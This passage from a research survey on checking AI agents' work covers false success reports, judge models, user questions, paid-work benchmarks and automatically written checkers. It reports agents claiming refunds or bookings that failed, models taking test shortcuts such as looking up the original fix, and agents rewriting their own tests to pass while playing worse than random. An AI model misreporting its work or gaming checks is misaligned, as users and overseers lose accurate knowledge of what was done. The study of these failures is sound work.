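In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' claims with these grades. The main data were 9,876 runs of τ²-bench by eight model families. A failed run counted as a false success if the agent's last message claimed a completed action, such as a refund, and didn't admit a problem. Advani sorted the messages with text patterns, which agreed with human labels in 91.5 percent of 200 cases.

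| Tasks | Runs | Failed runs | Failures reported as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
| Shop | 4,029 | 895 | 47% |
| Phone support | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% |

These are shares of failed runs, and most runs succeeded. Even if every successful run ended with a claim of success, 11 to 12 percent of the success claims on airline and shop tasks would be false. The share of failures reported as success ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

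In AppWorld, some agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, 75.8 percent were marked "success". Advani left out two agent designs that report success whenever they finish. The models tested were much older ones, such as GPT-4o.

An agent can report a false success even when it did take the action it describes. For example, it may truthfully report that it issued a refund, but the amount was wrong. This leaves the customer in much the same position as a made-up refund would, because the matter looks closed and nobody follows it up.

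Advani then asked five judge models to spot the false successes on τ²-bench. Each judge worked under five prompts. One asked whether the agent had completed the task, and the others removed the agent's closing message, removed everything the agent had written, supplied a checklist, or asked for a turn-by-turn review. The score is the chance that a judge rates a false success as more suspicious than a real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best of the 25 combinations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, scored 0.64. Giving it the full task specification didn't help. The judges tended to trust confident endings, and rated agents that admitted failure as less successful than agents that wrongly claimed success. Newer judges may do better, since most of these were old when the study appeared.

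A simple classifier trained on the wording of labelled runs scored 0.83 on new tasks. If people reviewed the 10 percent of runs it rated most suspicious, they would find 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent using the best judge. Half of the runs it flagged would be false alarms. Its score fell below 0.70 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on shop tasks, or the reverse, so it would need labelled examples from each new kind of errand.

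The rate in phone support may be low because the customer could see whether the phone worked. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, because it rests on 15 false successes in one kind of task.

### A persistent goal in a personal agent

Hermes Agent is a personal agent that people can use through messaging apps such as Telegram. Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* documents a command modelled on the one in Codex. After each turn, a judge model reads the goal, roughly the last 4 kilobytes of the agent's latest reply, and a list of the agent's background processes. The judge then returns "done", "continue", "blocked" or "wait". The loop pauses after 20 turns by default, and it continues if the judge fails.

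For the dinner, this judge might see little more than a sentence saying that the agent had booked a table for six, the kind of evidence that misled Advani's judges. Nous Research acknowledges that the judge sometimes passes unfinished work and offers two ways to make the check stricter.

One option is a contract that names the outcome, the proof required, what must not change, what is in scope and when to stop and ask. The host could require the text of the restaurant's confirmation as proof and tell the agent to stop and ask if the restaurant requests a deposit. But the proof would still reach the judge through the agent's reply.

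The other is a gate, a command that must succeed before Hermes consults the judge. A gate could look up the reservation directly, if the restaurant's system allowed it. The documentation's examples involve code and files, so they don't show how well the loop handles errands.

### What asking gains and costs

Chen and colleagues measured how much an agent's success depends on information that only the user has. They adapted AppWorld into 516 tasks in which something was unclear, impossible or in need of approval. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 12.8 percent of tasks when the simulated user refused to answer questions, 41.8 percent when the user answered them, and 78.1 percent when the model had all the answers from the start. Much of the difficulty was therefore in recognising what to ask and using the reply.

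Phone agents have the same problem. In Ning and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 completed 91.6 percent of the required actions but got everything right on only 47.7 percent of the 130 tasks. It asked for fewer than half of the details that only the user knew. In one such error, an agent booked a round trip for the dates the app had already filled in, without asking the user.

Ning and colleagues then had two agents search the request and the user's history for gaps, and ask about them, before starting work:

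| | Tasks fully right | Needed details requested | Messages to user per task | Requests that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, as usual | 39.2% | 25.7% | 0.24 | 60.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, asking first | 53.8% | 85.0% | 1.37 | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, as usual | 26.2% | 21.2% | 0.21 | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, asking first | 35.4% | 69.0% | 0.84 | 60.9% |

For Sonnet, this comes to about eight extra messages for each additional task it got right. That is reasonable when a mistake could lose the user a deposit, but too many for choosing a playlist.

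Requiring a model to ask a question before it acts doesn't guarantee better results. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated people of different ages and backgrounds put 74 web tasks into their own words. Across nine models, the average share of requirements met fell from 68.9 percent with the original instructions to 44.1 percent with the reworded ones. When GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question before acting, its score on the reworded tasks went from 43.4 to 42.1 percent.

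One reason the agents didn't gain more from asking questions is that only 24 percent of their questions in the main experiment concerned a requirement the user had left out. Another is that in 60 percent of the cases that lost points, the agent acted on what the user said but still got something wrong. Ning and colleagues' agents may have gained more because they first worked out what was missing, and because asking could help more on their tasks.

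The best agents in Liu's tests asked few unnecessary questions. Among 17 open-weight models, success ranged from 2 to 82 percent, and the more successful models generally interrupted the user less. Some of the weakest repeated the same question until they ran out of steps. Two hand-written programs scored 100 percent. One asked only necessary questions, while the other asked about everything, averaging 2.12 unnecessary questions per errand. The models also skipped questions they were clearly instructed to ask. In 22 percent of ordinary bookings, they submitted a personal detail that the user had wanted to approve first.

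A user can sometimes prevent a mistake by stating a preference in advance. When Liu's agents had to cancel a subscription, the site offered discounts and pauses to keep the customer. Agents accepted one of these offers in 168 of 1,343 attempts, and three models accounted for nearly all of the 168. When the instructions included one sentence ruling out such offers, no agent accepted any.

### The user as the last checker

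The host can judge whether a restaurant suits the guests, but may have only the agent's report as evidence that the booking exists. In Liu's tests, 440 obstructed cancellations failed. In 184 of these, the agent told the user it had succeeded, so the user would have gone on paying. Li and colleagues' simulated users believed that 56 percent of failed tasks such as orders and bookings were done, but this fell to 27 percent after they saw what had changed on the site. An agent should therefore show its user the restaurant's confirmation and not just a summary.

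The user can also judge success more accurately than the checking program. In 11.2 percent of the cases that lost points in that study, the user had asked the agent to stop for a review or to leave the final step to them. The agent did so, but the checker marked the task as failed because it still tested the result against the original instruction.

Real people often disagree with the database check. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people. These participants judged 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33 percent of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the check, which can't distinguish a failure from a correct refusal or another acceptable solution. Some participants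 may also have believed an agent's false report of success.

The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with Zhou and colleagues' human participants and 77.8 percent of the time with the most favourable simulated customers. Simulated customers were more polite and supplied more information at once. Results from the other benchmarks, which all use simulated users, may therefore be too optimistic. Even the human participants were playing a role and had none of their own money or meals at stake.

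Evidence from people using agents for their own errands is thin, and none of these studies compared a goal-verification loop with a single attempt at such an errand. The closest to field data is *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 163,487 Reddit posts, many from communities of programmers. Of the 6,623 failures the researchers identified, 10.3 percent involved an agent misreporting what it had done, 4.2 percent involved a consequential or hard-to-reverse action taken without asking, and 1.2 percent involved unnecessary requests for permission. Because these figures come from complaints, they don't measure how often each failure happens. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, nearly half of them software engineers, who rated the most serious kinds of failure as the hardest to notice.

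## Paid freelance and professional projects

Paid work lets researchers compare an agent's result with what a professional produced for the same job. The broadest test of varied paid work, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), contains 240 such jobs, from animated advertisements and floor plans to sound effects for a video game.

### Would a client accept it?

The researchers, mostly from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, advertised on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and bought samples of finished work for an average of $41 each. They started with 550 samples from 358 freelancers, added some projects from elsewhere, and kept 240 after several rounds of review. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took over 100 hours or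 cost over $10,000.

The agent gets the brief, the input files, a list of file formats that the evaluators can open, and an instruction not to ask questions. The researchers left out work that requires contact with the client and work that takes time to show results, such as improving a site's search ranking. The index therefore avoids two of the hardest problems for a loop, unstated preferences and slow feedback. The researchers also left out content writing, because models could already do much of it.

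Three trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects accepted. If the professional's version has small flaws, the evaluators must forgive similar flaws in the agent's. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but some work, especially design, could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards.

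The evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5 percent of the work would agree 95 percent of the time. The researchers' other checks are more useful. They re-examined all the work the evaluators had accepted, and two of them judged work from 50 random projects and found none wrongly rejected. Acceptances were rare at the time, and the researchers expected agreement to fall as agents improved.

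### From 2.5 to 41.3 percent

| Results published | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects accepted, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

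The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figures from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The project counts are calculated from the percentages. Scale Labs, the part of Scale AI that runs the human evaluations, also lists these rates for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, whose results differ by one project. Fable 5.2's rate is more than double the 17.9 percent of its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

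Agents have clearly become much better at varied paid work. In 2025, some delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, or showed a house that looked different from one view to the next. About 18 percent of the deliverables had corrupted files and 36 percent were incomplete. Simple checks could have caught many of these faults, and Mazeika and colleagues attributed many failures to agents' inability to verify and correct their work.

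The time a person needs for a project is a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed at it. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed level or rose slightly on longer projects. In minutes, agents could finish some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a fast game.

### A demanding client in the harness

For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety added a goal-verification loop. A separate critic agent reviews each piece of work as a demanding client would, by opening the files, taking screenshots and comparing the results with the brief. The worker agent then revises until the critic accepts the work or the budget runs out. The published description gives one critic role for all projects, from engagement rings to tree-care advertisements, so this is close to a strictly general loop.

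The Center for AI Safety reports that the loop improves results and helps turn extra spending into better work, but gives no figure for the gain. Since 2025 it had also moved the agents to Claude Code or Codex and given them over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and access to a powerful GPU. It had raised the budget from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The improvement in results since 2025 therefore combines the effects of better models, tools, budgets and the loop. All three July models had the critic, so the critic can't explain why Fable 5 did better than the other two. Anthropic's page doesn't state which harness or budget produced Fable 5.2's 41.3 percent.

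The Center for AI Safety also did not report how often the critic passed bad work. But it tested an automated judge with a similar job. The judge opened both the agent's and the professional's files and decided whether a client would accept the agent's version. After the researchers tuned its threshold to match human verdicts on four earlier models, the judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.3 percent. For Opus 4.8, the judge accepted 18.8 percent and people accepted 8.3 percent. Even if the judge accepted everything that people did, at least 65 percent of its acceptances for GPT-5.5 and at least 56 percent for Opus 4.8 were wrong.

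In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. A judge would have to open the model in the right software and inspect its geometry to discover this. The Center for AI Safety attributes the judge's errors to agents being weak at this kind of work.

The loop itself may be another cause. If the worker revised until an AI critic approved the work, it would tend to remove the faults that an AI judge can detect and leave the rest. A judge tuned on work that hadn't been revised this way would then score the result too highly. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

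### Whether the third draft beat the second

One project asks for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. If an agent's second draft has crude prongs and its third has better prongs but a file that won't open, a client would reject both. As with the dinner menus that all cost over $80, rejection alone doesn't show that the third is worse. The evaluators see only the agent's final submission, so they also can't tell whether it spoiled an acceptable earlier draft.

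Comparing drafts directly would show more. The index has a second measure that makes direct comparisons, but between different agents. Evaluators look at two agents' attempts at the same project and decide which is closer to acceptable, or whether they are equally close. If both are acceptable, evaluators compare their overall quality instead. Mazeika and colleagues convert the choices into an Elo rating, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

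Evaluators gave the same answer 56.9 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. They chose opposite winners only 5.9 percent of the time, so most disagreements were about whether either attempt was better. Two drafts by the same agent would probably be more alike and harder to rank. A loop could allow for this by keeping the older draft unless the new one clearly wins, as Wu and colleagues' voting rule did.

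### Blind comparison by professionals

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) mainly evaluates models by comparing their work with that of humans. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and estimated that they would take an expert about seven hours on average. The deliverables include slide decks, spreadsheets and design files.

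Other professionals from the same occupation then ranked the work of models and people without being told its source. Each comparison took more than an hour. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used long dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

On the 220 GDPval tasks that OpenAI made public, professionals rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the human version 47.6 percent of the time. In the same month, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5 percent. GDPval's tasks are shorter, and each prompt supplies the full context, so the two scores measure quite different things. Tokenfeed's *Claude Fable 5 arrives atop every benchmark it was tested on* reports a more recent result, from June 2026, in which Fable 5 has an Elo rating of 1,932 on GDPval-AA, an agentic version of GDPval. That rating can't be converted into a win rate against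 human professionals without a rating for them on the same scale.

OpenAI also trained an automatic grader, which agreed with the professionals 66 percent of the time. That is close to the 71 percent rate at which the professionals agreed with one another, but the grader would still be a weak guide for a loop. If agreement meant accuracy, it would be about as accurate as the 65 percent checker in the autoresearch example, which kept more bad changes than good ones.

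Patwardhan and colleagues tested what happens when an agent has to inspect its work. They told GPT-5 to check its files rigorously and to convert them into images to see the layout. The share of agents that did this rose from 15 to 97 percent. Black squares, which had spoiled more than half of the PDFs, disappeared. The share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell only from 86 to 64 percent, which means many agents looked at bad slides and still submitted them.

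The new prompt also raised the win rate against professionals by 5 points. It included other advice, such as avoiding unusual characters and excess text, and that advice alone could have prevented some of the black squares. In the same round of improvements, the researchers gave the agent more web access and had a judge model pick the best of four attempts. The test shows that simple instructions can improve office work, but it doesn't measure the effect of repeated checking and revision.

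### Forty ways to fail

Lawyers can grade an agent's work on dozens of separate criteria instead of giving it a single overall grade. *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), from the legal AI company Harvey, presents tasks that each contain an instruction, a client's documents and a requirement to produce work that a lawyer can review. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes one in which an agent advising on a $458 million company purchase has to read eight major contracts, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric for this task has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues hidden in the documents.

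The agent completes a task only if it meets every criterion. This is a severe standard even for an agent that rarely makes mistakes. If a task has *n* independent criteria and the agent meets each with probability *p*, it meets all of them with probability *pⁿ*. For 40 criteria this gives:

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Average number met, of 40 | Chance of meeting all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36.0 | 1.5% |
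| 95% | 38.0 | 13% |
| 98% | 39.2 | 45% |
| 99% | 39.6 | 67% |

If a task has 40 independent requirements, an agent that meets each one 98 percent of the time completes fewer than half of its tasks. Small improvements on each requirement can also produce large jumps in complete successes. If projects on the Remote Labor Index worked this way, the rise from Fable 5.1's 17.9 percent acceptance to Fable 5.2's 41.3 percent would require the success rate on each requirement to improve from 95.8 to 97.8 percent. This is only an illustration, because the index has no such list of requirements.

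*HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), from the testing company Vals AI, shows the same gap on 120 private tasks from Harvey's benchmark. The best model in November, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3 percent of criteria but completed 27.1 percent of tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6 percent and completed 16.3 percent. Fable 5.2, the leader on the Remote Labor Index, completed only 5.0 percent and ranked 37th of 44 models. A high score on one broad collection of professional work is evidently a poor guide to performance on another, though different harnesses may also account for some of the difference.

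Real criteria aren't independent. If they were, Gemini 4 Argon would complete 11 percent of tasks, assuming about 59 criteria per task, the average in a public sample. It actually completes 27 percent, so its errors must be concentrated in some of the tasks. One reason may be that a single missed issue could fail several criteria at once, about six in the company purchase task. An agent that found each of that task's nine issues with probability 98 percent, and handled perfectly every issue it found, would complete the task 83 percent of the time. If it instead had a 98 percent chance of meeting each of 57 independent criteria, it would complete the task 32 percent of the time.

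Under this rule, an error in the rubric can make a whole task impossible. Harvey has since removed 17 criteria that no agent could meet. If each was in a different task, 14 percent of the tasks had been impossible. Vals AI also found that the judge models couldn't detect tracked changes in Word files, although some criteria required the agent to mark its edits with them.

### How well models apply the criteria

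Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2026) tested judge models on this kind of grading in *Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents*. The team, from Harvey and the agent software company LangChain, had one agent attempt 40 of the legal tasks. Several models then graded its work on 2,348 criteria. For reference grades, the team used Claude Opus 4.7, which judged one criterion at a time.

GPT-5.5 came closest to Opus, agreeing on 95.7 percent of criteria. The two disagreed on about 101 criteria, or between two and three per task. When one failed criterion means the whole task fails, the result will often depend on which judge a firm uses.

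The researchers cared most about false passes, where a judge passes a criterion that Opus failed:

| Judge model | False passes, one criterion at a time | False passes, whole rubric at once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, stricter prompt | 9.5% | 14.2% |

Grading the whole rubric at once costs about a tenth as much, but the grades generally agree less with Opus's. DeepSeek's mistakes often came from passing an answer that was related to a criterion but didn't satisfy every part of it. The stricter prompt, which the researchers developed with an autoresearch loop, made DeepSeek split each criterion into a checklist. They tuned the prompt on earlier results from the same comparison, so its small gain may not carry over to new tasks.

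These rates matter more in a loop than in a single grading. Suppose a memo fails three criteria and the agent repairs every fault the judge reports. Suppose also that the judge repeats its own mistakes in each round and misses faults independently, at the rates for judging one criterion at a time. The loop would then accept a memo with at least one remaining fault 26 percent of the time with the stricter DeepSeek judge and 86 percent of the time with Haiku.

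All of this assumes that Opus is right. Trivedy and colleagues didn't compare the judges with lawyers, so a fault that every model overlooks would count as agreement.

### Partial credit

The number of criteria met can guide revision, but it is a poor basis for deciding when to stop. A memo that meets 39 of 40 criteria may have missed the clause that lets a major customer cancel its contract. A firm could make certain criteria mandatory and use the count for the rest, but a lawyer would first have to decide which ones should be mandatory.

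Partial credit can also make work look closer to usable than it is. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average against Epoch AI's rubrics. When Hong (2026) tested newer models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

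Two pieces of work can also meet the same share of criteria but differ in quality. Anthropic lists both a rubric score and an Elo rating for AA-Briefcase, another test of office work. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 have almost the same rubric scores, 61.5 and 61.2 percent, but Opus 5.5's Elo rating is 131 points higher. On the usual Elo scale, Opus 5.5's work would win about 68 percent of direct comparisons with Fable 5.1's. A loop that used only the rubric score would rate the two models' work almost equally.

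## Writing a checker automatically for each new task

Someone usually has to write a rubric before a judge model can apply it, and that work is a large obstacle to using one loop on every kind of task. If a model could write a good checker for any task, the loop could stay the same and would be general in the strict sense. The terminal agents that Luo and colleagues studied already wrote their own checks, but each agent was checking a solution it had just written, so it could repeat its own misunderstanding. Recent work has a separate agent write the checks.

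### How Veritas writes a checker

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which an agent writes a checker for each new task. The agent receives the task statement and the starting files or database, then writes a program that will pass or fail later attempts. It never sees a reference solution, the official tests or an attempt at the task. The harness then runs the program. If the program crashes or passes something known to be wrong, such as the unchanged starting files, the agent gets one chance to rewrite it.

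Veritas adds three things to an ordinary coding agent. One is the *evidence header*, which lists what the checker will be able to read when it runs. This may be less than the agent can see while writing the checker. Every check must use evidence on the list, and the final state overrides the transcript wherever it can settle a question. For example, one banking task from τ²-bench required the worker to verify a customer's identity, which leaves a record in the database. Zhang and colleagues removed that step from a correct run but kept the conversation in which the customer gave her date of birth. A checker written by plain OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, passed the run because of the conversation. Veritas's checker looked for the database record and failed the run.

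The *rule library* covers requirements that a task leaves unstated, such as getting a customer's confirmation before issuing a refund. It holds 19,603 entries on finance, law, airlines and banking, all but 775 of them from a collection of experts' grading criteria. The agent searches the library only when the checker will have the transcript, because the rules concern what the worker said or did. It then uses only the rules that apply.

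The nine *authoring principles* are the same for every task. A programmer would normally test the checker on attempts at the task, but none exist yet, so the principles replace those tests. The checker must judge outcomes instead of methods, and it must fail a worker that only claims success. Each comparison should be as loose as it can be while still separating right work from wrong.

### How often the checkers were right

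To test the checkers, Zhang and colleagues collected attempts such as a reference solution, the same solution with a line missing, and an empty run. They compared each verdict with the benchmark's official one, after discarding cases in which they had found the official verdict to be wrong. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*

where *pₒ* is the share of verdicts that match and *pₑ* is the share that would match by chance. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance scores 0. If half the attempts were right and the checker passed half of them, a kappa of 0.787 would mean a correct verdict 89 percent of the time. A missing verdict counts as a wrong one, which can push the score below zero.

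All eight harnesses in the comparison ran the same model, GLM-5.2:

| Harness | τ²-bench | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | TB-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veritas | 0.787 | 0.720 | 0.465 | 0.548 |
| Claude Code | 0.726 | 0.557 | 0.238 | 0.144 |
| Codex | 0.688 | 0.599 | 0.387 | 0.351 |
| OpenCode | 0.563 | 0.678 | 0.336 | 0.474 |
| Hermes | 0.287 | 0.503 | 0.087 | 0.023 |
| pi | 0.238 | 0.693 | 0.048 | −0.201 |
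| Terminus 2 | 0.185 | 0.518 | −0.043 | 0.165 |
| Gemini CLI | 0.164 | 0.396 | 0.022 | 0.084 |

Veritas came first on all four benchmarks, but its lead over the best plain harness was at most 0.08, and two runs of plain Claude Code on τ²-bench differed by that much. The comparison with plain OpenCode is more informative, because Veritas is OpenCode with the three additions. These additions raised agreement by 0.22 on τ²-bench and by 0.04 to 0.13 elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues had developed Veritas on the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks, so the last two columns are a better test of how it handles new tasks. TB-Science contains scientific computing tasks.

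The advantage also depends on the model. With Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Veritas beat each model maker's own harness on all four benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it lost to Codex on three benchmarks and produced too few checkers to be scored on the fourth.

Some harnesses scored badly because they often produced no working checker. On Terminal-Bench, pi's checkers gave the most accurate verdicts (kappa 0.671), but 67 of the 189 attempts got no verdict.

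### Too strict and too lenient

Generated checkers mostly erred by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's checkers rejected 89 percent of the damaged solutions but accepted only 45 percent of the reference solutions. In the terms used for the dinner plan, *c* is 0.89 and *f* is 0.55. A pass from these checkers multiplies the odds that a solution is right by 0.45/0.11, or about 4, compared with 2.3 when the terminal agents checked their own work. An alarm multiplies the odds that the solution is wrong by only 1.6, compared with about 6 for the agents' own checks. These ratios are rough because the two studies used different tasks and deliberately damaged files are probably easier to catch than real mistakes.

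Weak alarms are a particular problem for a loop because each alarm sends the agent back to work. A generated program will normally repeat its mistake, as the search that flags butternut squash does, so the agent must either use up its budget or change a correct solution until it passes the faulty check. Zhang and colleagues had not yet tried their checkers inside an improvement loop, so nobody knows how often this would happen.

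Official checkers more often made the opposite mistake of accepting wrong or incomplete work. On 23 of the 146 τ²-bench airline and banking tasks that Zhang and colleagues audited, an agent that did nothing got full marks. On 33 others, the official check passed at least one attempt with a step missing or a detail slightly wrong. On 36 of 106 tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, a correct solution with a piece removed got full marks. In another benchmark, the checker for a data-processing task compared only five totals, so it accepted a result that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

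The agent wrote worse checkers when it had more information but no guidance on how to use it. With the evidence header and the library but no authoring principles, agreement on τ²-bench was 0.250, compared with 0.563 for plain OpenCode. The agent wrote more checks, and these rejected more correct attempts.

### Improving the worker and the checker together

A checker written before the work begins can't take into account what the work reveals. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an Actor to do the work and an Evaluator to inspect it. Each has its own instructions, skills and working rubric, all of which can be edited during the task. The model and the user's request stay fixed, and everything else resets before the next task.

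In the first round, the Actor makes two attempts. The Evaluator opens the resulting files or application records, runs checks, and reports which requirements each attempt meets, breaks or leaves unresolved. A selector picks the better attempt, and an editor proposes changes to the Actor, the Evaluator or both. Each of the next two rounds then has four steps:

1. The current Actor and the proposed one each make a fresh attempt.
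2. The current Evaluator and the proposed one inspect the same attempts.
3. A reviewer compares their reports twice, in opposite orders. The new Evaluator replaces the old one only if its findings are better supported both times.
4. The winning Evaluator's findings decide which attempt to keep, including attempts from earlier rounds. The new Actor replaces the old one only if its own fresh attempt clearly wins.

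In one task, the Actor had to send a press release to suitable journalists, but couldn't open the contact spreadsheet and sent nothing. The Evaluator found another command that could read it. The editor added that command to the Actor's instructions and had the Evaluator use it as a check whenever an Actor claimed that a file was unavailable. In the next round, the new Actor sent the release to three eligible outlets.

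Lin and colleagues tested the method on 600 office workflows from AutomationBench, 97 customer-service tasks for a simulated bank, and 133 GDPval tasks. The GDPval figures are rubric scores from a judge model, and the others are pass rates.

| | AutomationBench | Banking | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% | 70.8% |
| Strongest rival method without outside feedback | 33.7% | 45.4% | 80.1% |
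| Verify by Doing, Evaluator only reads the transcript | 34.3% | 46.0% | 80.5% |
| Verify by Doing, Evaluator never updated | 35.4% | 47.1% | 81.1% |
| Full Verify by Doing | 37.0% | 49.5% | 82.4% |
| Search guided by the benchmark's own scores | 42.6% | 56.4% | 83.6% |

On the first two sets, the method achieved about 70 percent of the improvement from a search with access to the real scores. It also outperformed the competing methods with a second model. Updating the Evaluator added only 1.3 to 2.4 points, about as much as results varied between runs. There is better evidence that the Evaluator improved from a test in which both versions chose from the same six attempts at each AutomationBench task. The original picked a passing attempt 31.2 percent of the time, and the updated version 35.8 percent.

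### What ties the checker to the truth

Verify by Doing's loop receives no score or correct answer. Its Evaluator judges the work using the user's fixed request and the files and records it inspects, but it can misinterpret what they show. In one finance task, the Evaluator mistook the date a file was saved for the report's date. It therefore classed all six invoices as long overdue, and the loop replaced a correct report with a wrong one. The Actor, Evaluator and reviewer all ran on the same model, so they could share such a mistake. The method also needs an environment that it can reset between attempts, which rules out most paid bookings.

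Checks can become much less reliable when an agent controls both the work and the tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), seven models wrote programs to play five Atari games and could rewrite both the programs and their tests over ten rounds. In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on its own tests, but 15 of the programs did worse in the game than random play.

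Guo and colleagues then added a hidden check that played both the old and new programs and reverted any change that made the results clearly worse. The agent learned only whether the check had accepted its change. On Breakout, average scores rose for all six models tested, in one case from 7.9 to 30.0. In a smaller test with equal numbers of proposals, the average rose from 7.7 to 13.9 when the harness reverted changes using the agent's own tests, and to 15.4 with the hidden check, so much of the benefit there came from being able to undo a change. The hidden check was easy to provide because Atari games keep score.

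Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, use deliberately damaged answers to choose a checker for tasks that have no score. A model damages one quality of an answer, for instance by leaving out required content or adding an unsupported claim. It also writes several candidate checkers. The harness compares the checkers on the kind of damage each detects least well, and keeps the one with the best result. That checker points out one weakness in each draft, and the revision replaces the draft only if it scores higher.

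Here a generated checker works inside a loop, though with only one revision. In the final evaluation, across six sets of open-ended tasks, the result beat a direct answer 59.0 percent of the time with a small model and 57.2 percent with a larger one, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Tests on spoiled answers can show that a checker detects an unsupported claim, but not how much the user cares about one.

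### Tests, rubrics, users and agents

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, describe four kinds of checker that Alibaba's Qwen team used to train coding agents.

For bug fixes, the team used tests. These sometimes checked for requirements that weren't in the instructions, and the model learned shortcuts such as looking up the original fix. It passed the tests using a shortcut in 28.6 percent of attempts. When the team penalised shortcuts during training, that share fell to 0.6 percent, and the share of attempts that passed without a shortcut rose from 40.2 to 60.5 percent.

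Judge models evaluated web pages using checklists that averaged 26 items. Their ranking of eight models was close to the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, but they agreed with people on only 34 to 41 percent of individual comparisons. That figure presumably counts ties as a third outcome, since random guessing between two outcomes would agree about half the time. A loop has to judge individual results, so the low agreement on individual comparisons matters more for it than the ranking. When models were trained using judges that only read the code and looked at screenshots, they also wrote longer and longer code. A judge that scored recordings of the page in use avoided this.

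Users were the most faithful checkers, but they rarely gave a clear verdict. In the team's records of engineers working with a coding assistant, 20.0 percent of replies after the opening request were negative and 3.5 percent were positive. The rest were neutral, often because the engineer moved on to the next request.

For whole programs, an evaluating agent wrote and ran its own tests. Early versions of the agent often read the code without running it, and later ones sometimes fixed the program's bugs before grading it. Over four versions of its instructions, the rate at which the agent picked the best of up to four programs rose from 57.9 to 67.4 percent. A fifth version with more detailed rules lowered the rate to 59.6 percent, another case where more guidance made a checker worse.

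Wang and colleagues want a checker to be cheap, faithful to what the user wants and hard to exploit, but they argue that most kinds meet only two of these criteria. Tests cover too little of what the user wants, judge models can be exploited, and experts are too expensive. They conclude that no fixed checker will remain adequate as models improve. They used each of the four kinds of checker on a different type of task, so their results don't show which is best, but each had a serious weakness even on the task they chose it for.

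### Is checking easier than doing?

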